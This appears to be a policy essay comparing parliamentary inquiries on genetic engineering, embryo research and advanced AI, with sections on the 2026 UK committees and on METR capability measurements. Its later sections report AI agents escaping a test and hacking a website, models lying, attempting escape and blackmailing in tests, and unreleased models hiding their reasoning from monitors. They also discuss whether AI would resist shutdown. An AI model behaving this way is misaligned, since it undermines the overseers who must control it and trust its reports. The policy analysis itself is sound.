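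### Why parliament loosened the Act in 1993

Many of the people who had asked for the Act soon complained about it. A research laboratory at safety level 1, which the Act defined as posing no risk, had to register and wait up to three months before it could start. Some laboratories said they waited two years. A legislator who had helped write the Act told Bandelow that universities had to submit 15 copies of 90-page applications and freeze blood samples from everyone involved, including the cleaners.

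Nobody had planned this. Legislators had drafted the Act in a hurry and left important terms unclear. Bavaria, which favoured light regulation, had insisted on detailed ordinances and on giving the states control over contained work. About thirty authorities then interpreted the rules, some of them in states whose governments were critical of the technology. Gloede and colleagues report that companies complained the Act had brought neither the legal certainty nor the public acceptance they had hoped for.

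In February 1992 two Bundestag committees heard scientists, companies, unions, officials and critics. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Forschung, Technologie und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (1992) summarises the evidence. Most users of the technology wanted simpler procedures. But two industry witnesses, Horst-Dieter Schlumberger of the chemical industry's association and Rudolf Werner of the drug company Thomae, said the Act did not need amending at that time. Schlumberger wanted the states to apply it uniformly. Beatrix Tappeser of the Öko-Institut, who had helped organise the critics' symposium in Heidelberg, was also a witness.

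The research committee nevertheless called for an amendment in November 1992, arguing that companies and scientists were leaving Germany. The Social Democrats tabled a rival text, the *Änderungsantrag* (amendment motion) by Vosen, Catenhusen and colleagues. In a small left-wing group's *Entschließungsantrag* (motion for a resolution, 1992), Fischer instead asked the Bundestag to condemn all releases.

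The amendment took effect on 22 December 1993. It changed the rules mainly in these ways:

- A new level 1 facility had to wait one month instead of three, and a commercial one needed only to register.
- The ZKBS no longer reviewed level 1 work or standard experiments.
- Public hearings became much rarer, both for plants and for releases.

Bandelow explains the change partly by the recession and partly by the absence of the western Greens from the Bundestag after 1990. He also finds that officials and politicians had changed their beliefs as experience accumulated, and points to similar deregulation in other countries. Independent observers doubted that the Act had put Germany at a special disadvantage. The European Commission had complained that German law was too lax in some respects. The federal government rejected this complaint but publicly cited it as a reason to amend the Act, which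 it then made less strict.

Parliament relaxed the rules for routine laboratory work and for releases at the same time. The case for doing so was strong for laboratory work, where researchers had fifteen years of experience under the guidelines and the Act. It was weaker for releases, since Germany had carried out hardly any.

It also asked for a report on experience with the Act every three years, beginning in June 1993. The Bundesregierung (2001) delivered its second report in July 2001, when the third was already due. A bill printed by the Deutscher Bundestag (2007) continued in the same direction, replacing registration with a simple notice for work at levels 1 and 2.

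### The American bills that failed in 1977

The United States had faced the same choice ten years earlier. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research, issued guidelines for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The guidelines were binding only for federally funded work. That summer the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to pause the riskier experiments.

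In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an independent national commission to regulate all such research, while a competing House bill left the task to the health department. Some scientists at first welcomed a federal law because it might protect them from a patchwork of stricter local rules.

They turned against the bills during the summer. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June, specialists judged an epidemic from the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* very unlikely. The biologist Stanley Cohen reported that bacteria could join DNA from different species without human help. Scientific societies used these findings to lobby hard against the bills, and Kennedy dropped his own bill in the autumn. Neither chamber passed a bill, and the health institutes began to relax their guidelines in 1979.

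The scientists were largely right about the laboratory strain. But the bills would also have brought private companies under federal rules, and the Falmouth results gave no reason to oppose that. Gill cites the science journalism scholar Rae Goodell, who argued that reporters relied on scientists for information and so helped defeat the legislation and silence critics. Gill mentions this argument only in a footnote, and new evidence and lobbying may explain the defeat just as well.

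American scientists didn't need a law because the guidelines let them keep working, but Hoechst did need one after the Hessian ruling. This suggests that people may stop opposing a law that would regulate them when having no law becomes worse for them than having one.

### Warnock and the fourteen-day limit

British embryo researchers were in a similar position to Hoechst. In 1982, four years after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the government appointed a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to study IVF and embryo research. Its 1984 report recommended creating a licensing authority and making it a crime to keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than fourteen days after fertilisation.

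The limit had a biological basis. The primitive streak, a line of cells that marks the future axis of the body, appears at about day fifteen. Before that, an embryo can still split into twins, so one can argue that no single individual exists yet. That argument does not prove that earlier research is acceptable, and three members of the committee opposed all research on embryos. Warnock stressed that the law needed a line that everyone could understand and inspectors could check. A limit of fourteen days met that need better than one that depended on agreement about when an embryo deserves protection.

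Parliament did not immediately accept the limit. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for the second reading of Enoch Powell's private member's bill, which would have stopped embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. Researchers had seen how close they were to a ban, so they set up a voluntary licensing body and campaigned for a law along the lines Warnock had recommended.

The government put two clauses before parliament, one banning embryo research and one allowing it for up to fourteen days, and let members vote freely. In April 1990 the Commons chose the second by 364 to 193. Members had to decide the disputed question openly. The Bundestag never had such a clear choice on the release moratorium, which was one of about 200 points in a resolution.

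The fourteen-day limit also restricted research very little at first, because in 1984 nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for much longer than a week. Researchers first came close to the limit in 2016, after it had given them more than 25 years of legal certainty. Some have since asked parliament to extend it.

### Standing technology assessment offices

An inquiry commission disbands when it has reported, often just before parliament needs its advice, whereas a permanent office can return to a subject when the facts change. At a hearing in Bonn in the 1980s, a representative of the French parliament's technology office compared parliaments' efforts to control decisions in science with their early struggle to control public finances. According to Gill, he predicted that parliaments would decline if these efforts failed.

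The American Congress had created the first such office in 1972. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) produced about 750 studies in 23 years. A board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats from both chambers chose its larger studies. The staff worked with outside advisers, including industry representatives and critics, and usually described several policy options without recommending one. The office could follow genetic engineering as it moved from the laboratory to the field. It published a general study in 1981 and one on field tests of engineered organisms in 1988.

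The new Republican majority stopped funding the office in 1995 because it had promised to cut Congress's budget. The office cost about 22 million dollars a year. Critics said that its studies often took too long to be useful and that other institutions could do the same work. Some conservatives also remembered its sceptical reports on Ronald Reagan's missile defence plans. The two parties were equally represented on the office's board, but this didn't protect it from a majority that didn't value it. Congress never repealed the law that created the office. In 2019, Congress's audit office set up a larger technology team, which does some of the same work.

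The Bundestag opened its office for technology assessment in 1990, under a contract with the Karlsruhe research centre. One of its first tasks was a study of biological safety in genetic engineering. According to the Bundestag, the research committee ordered it in the same month that the Bundesrat approved the Act. After the hearing in February 1992, the governing parties had the office add a comparison of how other countries regulated the technology. Members discussed the interim results in workshops while they prepared the amendment, and all the committees involved received the final report before the vote.

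A one-off commission could not have done this. The office also did not have to negotiate a text that seventeen members could sign, so it could describe the additive and synergistic views side by side. It is less clear that the study changed the outcome, because the governing parties had decided to loosen the Act before the study was finished.

Permanent offices also depend on what legislators ask them to study. If the research committee had asked only how to speed up permits, the office could hardly have studied whether farmers needed engineered crops. Its staff also cannot vote, negotiate or draft a compromise, and few members read a study of several hundred pages. Catenhusen and Seesing, two of the three members who presented the committee's recommendation in November 1992, had begun learning about genetic engineering on the commission eight years before.

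## How parliaments have heard evidence on advanced AI

Since 2018, inquiries in Berlin, Washington and London have taken evidence on AI. The table compares five of them by what members had to find out, whom they heard, what they did when specialists disagreed, and how they worded their uncertainty. Only the German inquiry gave specialists a vote.

| Inquiry | Task | People heard | Disagreement | Wording on the gravest risks |
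|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bundestag commission, 2018–2020 | AI's social responsibility and its economic, social and ecological potential | 19 expert members and invited guests | Members added dissenting texts to the report | Largely treated superintelligence as speculation |
| US Senate forums, 2023 | Nine subjects, from innovation to "doomsday scenarios" | More than 150 guests | Guests argued in private, without a vote | Left the likelihood for committees to estimate |
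| House of Lords inquiry, 2023–2024 | Language models over the next three years | 41 witnesses | The committee chose between the views | Catastrophe "not likely within three years" |
| UK human rights inquiry, 2025–2026 | Whether existing law protects human rights | Witnesses in ten sessions | Witnesses answered separately | Proposed banning systems that could evade control |
| House of Commons inquiry, since October 2026 | Adoption, safety and governance of AI | Critics, companies and officials | Companies had to answer the critics | Risks "may outpace" people's ability to manage them |

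### The Bundestag's AI commission

The Bundestag set up an Enquete commission on AI in June 2018, with 19 legislators and 19 experts. The experts included the computer scientist Katharina Zweig and people from IBM, SAP, the digital industry's association and the services union ver.di. Apparently none of the experts was known mainly for research on loss of control over AI.

Most of the work took place in six groups, on the economy, the state, health, work, mobility and the media. The genetic engineering commission had also started from fields of application, with the same drawback. No group was responsible for loss of control, because it would be a problem in every field.

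The commission met mostly in private and reported in October 2020, in about 800 pages with many minority opinions. It distinguished "weak" AI, built for particular tasks, from "strong" AI, with human-like abilities, and concentrated on weak AI. It largely treated superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, as speculation. Many specialists would have agreed in 2020. But in May of that year, OpenAI had described GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many tasks without special training for each, which made the line between weak and strong AI harder to draw. The commission had ended by the time ChatGPT appeared in 2022, so it could not revise its view.

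The European Commission proposed the main law, the AI Act, in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. The European Parliament had its own special committee on AI from 2020 to 2022. Its chairman, Dragoș Tudorache, also became one of the two members who led the Parliament's negotiations on the act. As with Catenhusen and the German genetic engineering law, the committee's inquiry may have had its greatest effect through a legislator who learned from it.

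### Open hearings and closed forums in Washington

On 16 May 2023 a Senate subcommittee heard from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and the psychologist Gary Marcus. Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, but suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs. Altman answered by discussing jobs. Marcus told the senators that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not said what was. Altman then said that his industry could do significant harm to the world.

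The senators in Washington got this answer only because another specialist happened to be at the table and noticed the evasion. In New Zealand, cross-examination had made such corrections part of the procedure.

That autumn the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and three colleagues from both parties held nine private meetings called AI Insight Forums. At the first, more than 60 senators listened to over 20 guests, about half of them current or former heads of technology companies. Senators could submit questions in writing but could not ask them aloud. Elizabeth Warren objected that billionaires were lobbying Congress behind closed doors, and Josh Hawley stayed away. When Schumer asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI, every guest raised a hand. They could all agree because the question did not specify what the government should do.

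The eighth forum, in December 2023, covered "doomsday scenarios". Its guests ranged from researchers who feared human extinction to people who thought that fear was unfounded. Many of their written statements are public, but there is no transcript, so outsiders cannot see how either side answered the other.

In May 2024, after nine forums, the four senators published a "roadmap" for legislation. It called for at least 32 billion dollars a year for non-military AI research. It left it to the standing committees to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and to estimate how likely and how dangerous it was. The roadmap did not lead to a general federal law on AI safety.

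### The House of Lords forecast

In July 2023 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee began an inquiry into large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The inquiry looked three years ahead. Its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), draws on 41 expert witnesses and more than 900 pages of written evidence. The committee's adviser was Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford.

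Members found that people used terms such as "catastrophic" inconsistently, so they borrowed the scale of the government's National Risk Register. A "moderate" risk on this scale means between 41 and 200 deaths, and a "catastrophic" one means more than 1,000 deaths or economic damage in the tens of billions of pounds. The committee published three main judgements on 2 February 2024:

- The most immediate security risks over the next three years would be minor to moderate.
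- Catastrophic risks were not likely within three years, but the committee could not rule them out.
- Existential risks, meaning threats to human life worldwide, would almost certainly not appear within three years and very probably not within ten. Wider concern about them was "exaggerated".

The evidence for the first judgement mostly described what models could do in 2023. Witnesses and regulators told the committee that language models would make existing crimes easier before they created new kinds of danger. Chris Anley of the security company NCC Group said his firm saw little or no direct evidence of AI in the attacks it dealt with, and he rated the added risk as small to moderate. This evidence was careful, but it could not show what models would do two generations later.

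The Communications and Digital Committee's transcript *Large language models* (2023) records a session on 19 September 2023 in which the chair, Baroness Stowell, asked for a simple answer on whether language models presented a limited or an existential risk. Phil Blunsom, an Oxford professor and chief scientist of Cohere, a company that sells language models, said the risk was limited. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, did not completely disagree about existing models. But he thought they were one part of what was needed to build superintelligence, and that the biggest missing part was the ability to plan over long periods in the real world. Some of his colleagues believed there might be as little as five years left to work out what to do. Russell was more cautious but could not say with any certainty that superintelligence would take more than 20 years.

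Lord Griffiths told Russell that he had frightened the life out of him. Stowell asked Russell to explain the missing piece, then moved on. The next member asked about dangers in the following one to three years.

The choice of a three-year period decided much of the outcome, as the terms of reference had in Bonn. The shortest period Russell mentioned was five years, so his evidence had little bearing on a three-year forecast, but it should have counted against the ten-year one. Evidence about existing models also could not justify calling concern about existential risk "exaggerated".

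Russell wanted to put the burden of proof on developers. He compared this to a nuclear regulator requiring a design that fails no more than once in 10 million years. He doubted that any developer could guarantee even that its system would not copy itself. The Kalkar studies show how hard it is to confirm such a low failure rate for a reactor, let alone for a language model. The committee asked for a more practical version, mandatory safety tests of high-risk models, and called it naive to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms.

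### How the forecast looks in December 2026

The three years end in February 2027, and Britain has seen no known AI catastrophe on the committee's scale. The forecast has been right so far, but this is weak evidence that the committee judged the risk well. Suppose one forecaster had put the chance of a catastrophe in those three years at 5 percent and another at 30 percent. Three years without a catastrophe would have a probability of 95 percent under the first forecast and 70 percent under the second, which is a ratio of only about 1.4 to 1. The committee gave no number, so nobody can tell which of the two forecasters it was closer to.

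Its assumptions about capabilities are out of date. In early 2024 the committee thought that tools for mass-producing destructive cyber weapons appeared limited. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents, AI systems that act by themselves, escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister about this in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). In December the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models, reported that GPT-6 Astra had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, although the network had no active defenders. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so they now have part of the planning ability that Russell thought was missing.

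The committee's most useful warning was that there were no agreed signs of an approaching catastrophe. It called this an intelligence blind spot that needed immediate attention. Without such signs, a parliament cannot tell whether a quiet year means the danger is small or has not arrived yet.

The government replied to the report on 2 May 2024 (UK Parliament, *Large language models*), but the Lords did not debate it until 21 November (Hansard, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024). By then more than a quarter of the forecast period had passed, and the government that replied had left office.

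### Yampolskiy before the human rights committee

In July 2025 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has six members from each house, began to examine whether existing law was sufficient to protect human rights in the context of AI. The inquiry did not require members to consider superintelligence, but Lord Alton, their chairman at the time, wanted them to. In *Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry into artificial intelligence and human rights* (2025), Alton mentions that he had quoted Stephen Hawking's and Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about existential threats.

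On 17 December 2025 the committee heard two professors. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, studies AI safety. Ethan Mollick, of the Wharton business school, studies how AI affects work and education. The transcript, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), contains these exchanges among others:

| Question | Yampolskiy | Mollick |
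|---|---|---|
| Can large technology companies regulate themselves? | No, because they cannot control what they are developing | No, because they want to grow and cannot foresee all the effects |
| How can government best regulate AI? | As it regulates weapons of mass destruction, with bans, monitoring and international cooperation | By watching for harms and responding quickly |
| What will happen in the next ten years, and how certain is that? | Roughly human-level AI between 2027 and 2030, with a probability of about 90 percent, and superintelligence soon after | Large changes to work and education, and extreme risks that he cannot measure |
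| How concerned are you about superintelligence, from one to ten? | Eleven | Four or five |
| Which two things should the committee recommend? | Declare uncontrolled general superintelligence a security threat, and ban its development | Create a fast advisory or regulatory body, and invest in a few useful areas |

Lord Murray asked about the next ten years, and he was right to ask how certain the witnesses were. But nobody followed up on the 90 percent figure. Yampolskiy had based his dates on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and said the dates depended on the definition of AGI. Members did not ask which market or which definition he meant.

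Mollick then gave them a reason to distrust such forecasts. He said that in 2022 the best forecasters in one tournament gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and insiders gave it 8 percent. Two companies' systems reached that standard in 2025. This case shows that a precise percentage may be badly wrong, though not that forecasters usually underestimate AI. Mollick recommended planning for several scenarios, which is close to what the first nuclear commission did with its energy paths.

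Desmond Swayne, a Conservative, asked for the rating from one to ten after reading out the cover of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which a publisher or campaigner had apparently sent him. Yampolskiy later remarked that the two witnesses' average concern was about eight. That number means very little because it combines how likely each man thought a disaster was with how bad he thought it would be. Mollick explained that he was more sceptical about superintelligence but still worried because so much was at stake. Swayne would have learned more by asking each witness how likely a particular event was by a particular date, and then what observation would change that estimate.

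Yampolskiy's case for a ban had roughly four steps:

1. No company has published a method for controlling superintelligence at every level of ability.
2. In tests, existing systems have already lied, tried to escape and resorted to blackmail.
3. Human-level AI may be only a few years away, which leaves too little time to find a safe method.
4. Governments should therefore ban general superintelligence, and allow the research again if anyone finds a way to control it indefinitely.

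The argument for a temporary ban depends on the danger being serious and close, and on governments being able to enforce the ban. It does not require proof that control is impossible, which the first step does not provide. When Murray asked how anyone could stop the development, Yampolskiy admitted that no single tool would do it and that his proposals would at best delay the problem. He suggested that officials could look at the training data, because a system for one scientific problem needs much narrower data than a general one. Officials could use this test to tell a program that predicts protein shapes from a chatbot, but not to tell today's chatbots from a future superintelligence, since developers train both on very broad data.

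Members did not ask what evidence of control would be enough to lift the ban, nor did they ask the two witnesses to respond to each other's forecasts. Mollick said more than once that he was discussing nearer-term problems and did not want to contradict the fears about extinction. The session therefore avoided the false balance of the American climate hearings, but members barely explored the actual disagreement about how likely superintelligence was.

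Other sessions had the same weakness. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025) records that the doctor and broadcaster Kevin Fong called AGI a distraction at the first public hearing, in October 2025. He thought the important difference from earlier technology was that AI could pass as a person. Fong and Yampolskiy appeared seven weeks apart, so neither had to answer the other.

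According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, the consultant Kay Firth-Butterfield told members in January 2026 that most foundation models had "up to 60% hallucinations", or false statements presented as true, and that this did not improve as the models got better. The chairman thanked her for a comprehensive reply and went on to the next question. Her statement was far too general, because hallucination rates vary enormously with the test and have fallen on many tests. A specialist with the right to put questions could have corrected it quickly.

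### A proposed ban and a late reply

The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026. The committee had held ten oral sessions and received over 70 written submissions, with the law professor Karen Yeung as special adviser. Most of the report concerns discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress.

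One recommendation went much further. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) quotes its proposal for a law against developing or providing "very powerful AI systems", such as AGI and superintelligence, if they risked widespread and very serious harm. Those risks include the capacity to evade effective human control. The recommendation resembles what Yampolskiy had asked for, although other witnesses and members' own reading may have contributed to it.

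Readers could easily miss the proposed ban on superintelligence, which appears in a long list, as the German release moratorium did. The summary by the Joint Committee on Human Rights mentions only a ban on "the most dangerous uses of AI". Its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), gives subliminal techniques and the misuse of profiling and biometric data as examples of what the law might prohibit, but does not mention superintelligence. A ban on an entire class of AI deserved its own chapter, with the evidence for it and a way to decide which systems it covers. The committee left the exact list of prohibited practices to a public consultation.

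In July 2024 the government promised to seek legislation covering the developers of the most powerful models. By October 2025 it had not opened the consultation on its bill, and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, expected the bill to be very narrow. In February 2026 a minister told the Lords that the government would legislate "where necessary" (Hansard, 2026). Nine days after the human rights report, Narayan, the AI minister, wrote to another committee that he was still considering the full range of possible measures (Narayan, 2026).

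The government's reply to the human rights committee's report was due on 14 November 2026. The Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) reproduces campaigners' complaint to the prime minister that the government had missed the date. No AI Bill has followed the report so far.

Some members of the Lords would have preferred a different kind of inquiry from the start. In the debate *Superintelligent AI* (Hansard, 29 January 2026), Lord Clement-Jones recalled that the Lords' AI committee had recommended the Warnock approach for AI eight years earlier, and regretted that nobody had followed it. The AI committees have called for a regulator, as Warnock's did, but have not yet proposed a line as clear as her fourteen-day limit on embryo research.

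### The Commons inquiry of autumn 2026

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee worked much faster. On 22 September 2026 it invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to appear, and it announced possible questions in advance in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). One was whether the companies would accept a duty to report serious incidents, including deceptive behaviour, unauthorised copying and signs that human control might be failing. A company can answer this with yes or no more easily than it can answer whether AI is an existential risk.

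The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists three panels for the hearing on 13 October: four researchers and critics, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler; one representative from each of the four companies; and the director of the AI Security Institute with two senior officials. The committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) explains that members put the first panel's evidence directly to the companies. The critics did not themselves question the companies.

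The list also lacked an independent specialist who doubted the gravest risks. The critics were worried about AI safety, and the companies had products to defend. Members could have learned how worried insiders were without learning how many other specialists shared the worry. They did have some neutral help from *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing published the day before, which described disagreement about what the risks were, how likely they were and how to reduce them.

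Four weeks after the hearing, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agreed its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which could also draw on evidence heard in April. The report identifies ten gaps in British law and practice, including the lack of any statutory right to examine a model, duty to report incidents or power to stop a system. The AI Security Institute tests models only with the companies' agreement. The committee wrote that misuse, loss of control and other harms "may outpace" people's ability to understand and reduce them. This wording gives no probability, but the proposals depend less on one than a ban would, because a duty to report incidents, for example, is useful even if serious incidents turn out to be rare.

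The inquiry will remain open and produce further reports, so members can correct the first one if the facts change. Neither the Bundestag's AI commission nor the Lords inquiry could do that. But the committee worked so quickly that it had little time to ask outsiders to check its reasoning before it published.

### Counting AI witnesses

There seems to be no count of AI witnesses comparable to McCright and Dunlap's study of 287 testimonies on climate change, but witness lists for single sessions are public. Of the 11 witnesses at the Commons hearing in October 2026, four were researchers and critics, four came from AI companies and three came from government. One session is weak evidence about a whole inquiry, and the count doesn't measure how much influence each witness had.

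Sorting AI witnesses by affiliation would also be harder than it was for climate. Blunsom was both a university professor and a company's chief scientist when he told the Lords that language models presented a limited risk. Lord Booth-Smith, who represented Anthropic in October 2026, was a member of the House of Lords. In January 2026 James Drayson, head of the AI company Locai Labs, told the human rights committee that his company's chairman sat in the Lords, and a member added that the chairman was Drayson's father. A study that gave each person one affiliation would miss these connections. Researchers would have to record each witness's employers, shareholdings, earlier jobs and statements about the size of the risk.

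### Bills with and without an inquiry

California offers the clearest example of expert advice that led quickly to a law on advanced AI. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from large models and asked a group of specialists for advice. They reported in June 2025 and recommended more openness from developers, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Newsom signed a law with these elements that September. Because a governor had appointed the group, it was closer to a royal commission than to an Enquete commission. Legislators were already working on the new bill when the report appeared, but they could write the specialists' proposals into it almost directly.

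Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most far-reaching bill in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law, and no congressional inquiry into superintelligence seems to have preceded it. The closest was the private forum of December 2023, after which the senators, in their roadmap, asked committees to define AGI and estimate its dangers.

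Supporters of such bans argue that the danger is too urgent and too hard to reverse to wait for a long study. Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech in early December. A PoliticsHome article announcing a British bill to ban superintelligence gives the fullest version of the argument. According to the article, nobody will control a superintelligent system built with anything like today's methods, because it will resist shutdown, improve itself and copy itself. It would therefore endanger the country that built it as much as any other, so governments share an interest in an international agreement. Such an agreement is important because a national ban alone may only move the work abroad.

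Critics say the American bill would reach much further than its title suggests. The magazine *Reason* argued in November 2026 that it would criminalise today's AI. This is a serious objection to the bill's list of precursor traits, but the sponsors had a reason to include it. Inspectors cannot enforce a ban on building superintelligence if they wait until it exists. They need an earlier sign, which is likely to appear in some harmless systems too. The fourteen-day limit on embryo research largely avoided this problem.

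An inquiry could have tested possible signs against existing models to see how many models each one would catch. It would have taken time, but not necessarily years. The German AI commission needed more than two years, while the Commons committee produced a report within weeks of its October hearing. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) a priority for the next Congress. That ban would raise a similar problem, since AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies and legislators would have to specify how much of that work is too much.

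## Why claims about AI risk are harder for a parliament to test

The Kalkar reactor suited a slow inquiry because its basic design stayed the same while the rival teams did their calculations, a licensing authority held many of the documents, and a reactor doesn't behave differently when someone is analysing it. Lawmakers who study advanced AI have none of these advantages. They also have no past disasters to count, and nothing like the failure rates for pumps and control rods that engineers could use at Kalkar.

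### How much can change during one inquiry

A much-cited measure of AI progress comes from METR, an American non-profit organisation that tests AI models. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same ones. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of just under an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold every year, and found that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours.

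The genetic engineering commission worked for 29 months, from August 1984 to January 1987. Suppose a commission on AI took as long and the trend held:

1. Dividing 29 months by 3.6 gives about eight doublings.
2. Eight doublings multiply the time horizon by 2⁸, or 256.
3. If the best model could do one-hour tasks at the first sitting, the best model at the last sitting could do tasks of about 250 hours, which is more than six weeks of full-time work.

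This illustrates how quickly an inquiry's evidence can become outdated, but it is not a forecast. Small errors in the doubling time compound. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. Even so, a 10 percent change in either direction would put the increase over 29 months anywhere from 160-fold to nearly 500-fold. With METR's earlier doubling time of seven months, the increase would be only 18-fold.

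The extrapolation also soon becomes absurd. Germany's genetic engineering law took effect 71 months after the commission began. At the present rate, the time horizon would grow more than 800,000-fold in that time, from 27 hours to over 10,000 years of one person's work, and nobody can say what a task that long would be.

The trend could slow down or speed up. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) made up a large share of companies' spending on computing power. METR's November figures don't show one yet. Progress could speed up because AI increasingly helps to develop AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025,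 with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase.

Even people close to the data have trouble with such forecasts. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this seemed much too low, because a new model already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. In November, METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, close to her original prediction, although it had changed the tasks in the meantime.

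A model with twice the time horizon is not necessarily twice as capable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that getting from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both steps are tenfold. The research group Epoch AI also found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, which requires more judgement, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

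Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks benchmark-based time horizons give a badly misleading picture of practical work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), he compared them with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. For tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time, a benchmark-based estimate for the best model of early September was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate of about 12 minutes. When he compared the same models, the gap shrank to 33 times. Some of the remaining gap may be due to staff giving models tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam himself discusses. But even if he is only partly right, legislators should not assume that a model with a time horizon of a week can reliably do a week's work.

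The time horizon does not measure danger either. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's chart does not show how likely an AI takeover is. Even at the old, slower rate, the systems an inquiry examined would differ greatly from those in use when parliament voted. Working in stages would help. At the present rate, the time horizon would grow about threefold in a six-month stage, which is fewer than two doublings. The inquiry could also choose a set of tests at the start, ask a testing organisation to repeat them shortly before the vote, and state in advance which results would change a recommendation.

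### Evidence that only the companies hold

The models that witnesses describe in public are not the strongest ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, that these had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The most advanced models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

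Mills did not name these sources, and readers cannot tell how many employees share their view. AI companies may also benefit when people believe their products are extraordinarily powerful. But published results show that stronger models exist, since an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The companies did not dispute this in their replies to Mills. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe.

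The British government can learn more about AI systems than the public can. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from its AI Security Institute (AISI) says the institute had studied more than 30 advanced systems by December 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the main subjects as cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people. The institute describes what systems can do but does not recommend policy, so members of parliament with different views can use its findings. But it depends on companies' consent, so it might never get to study a model that a company intends to keep for its own use.

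METR's work at Anthropic shows what voluntary access can and cannot provide. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) relied solely on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers saw much more, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other developers progress faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it had secured the right to say when a finding depended significantly on redacted information.

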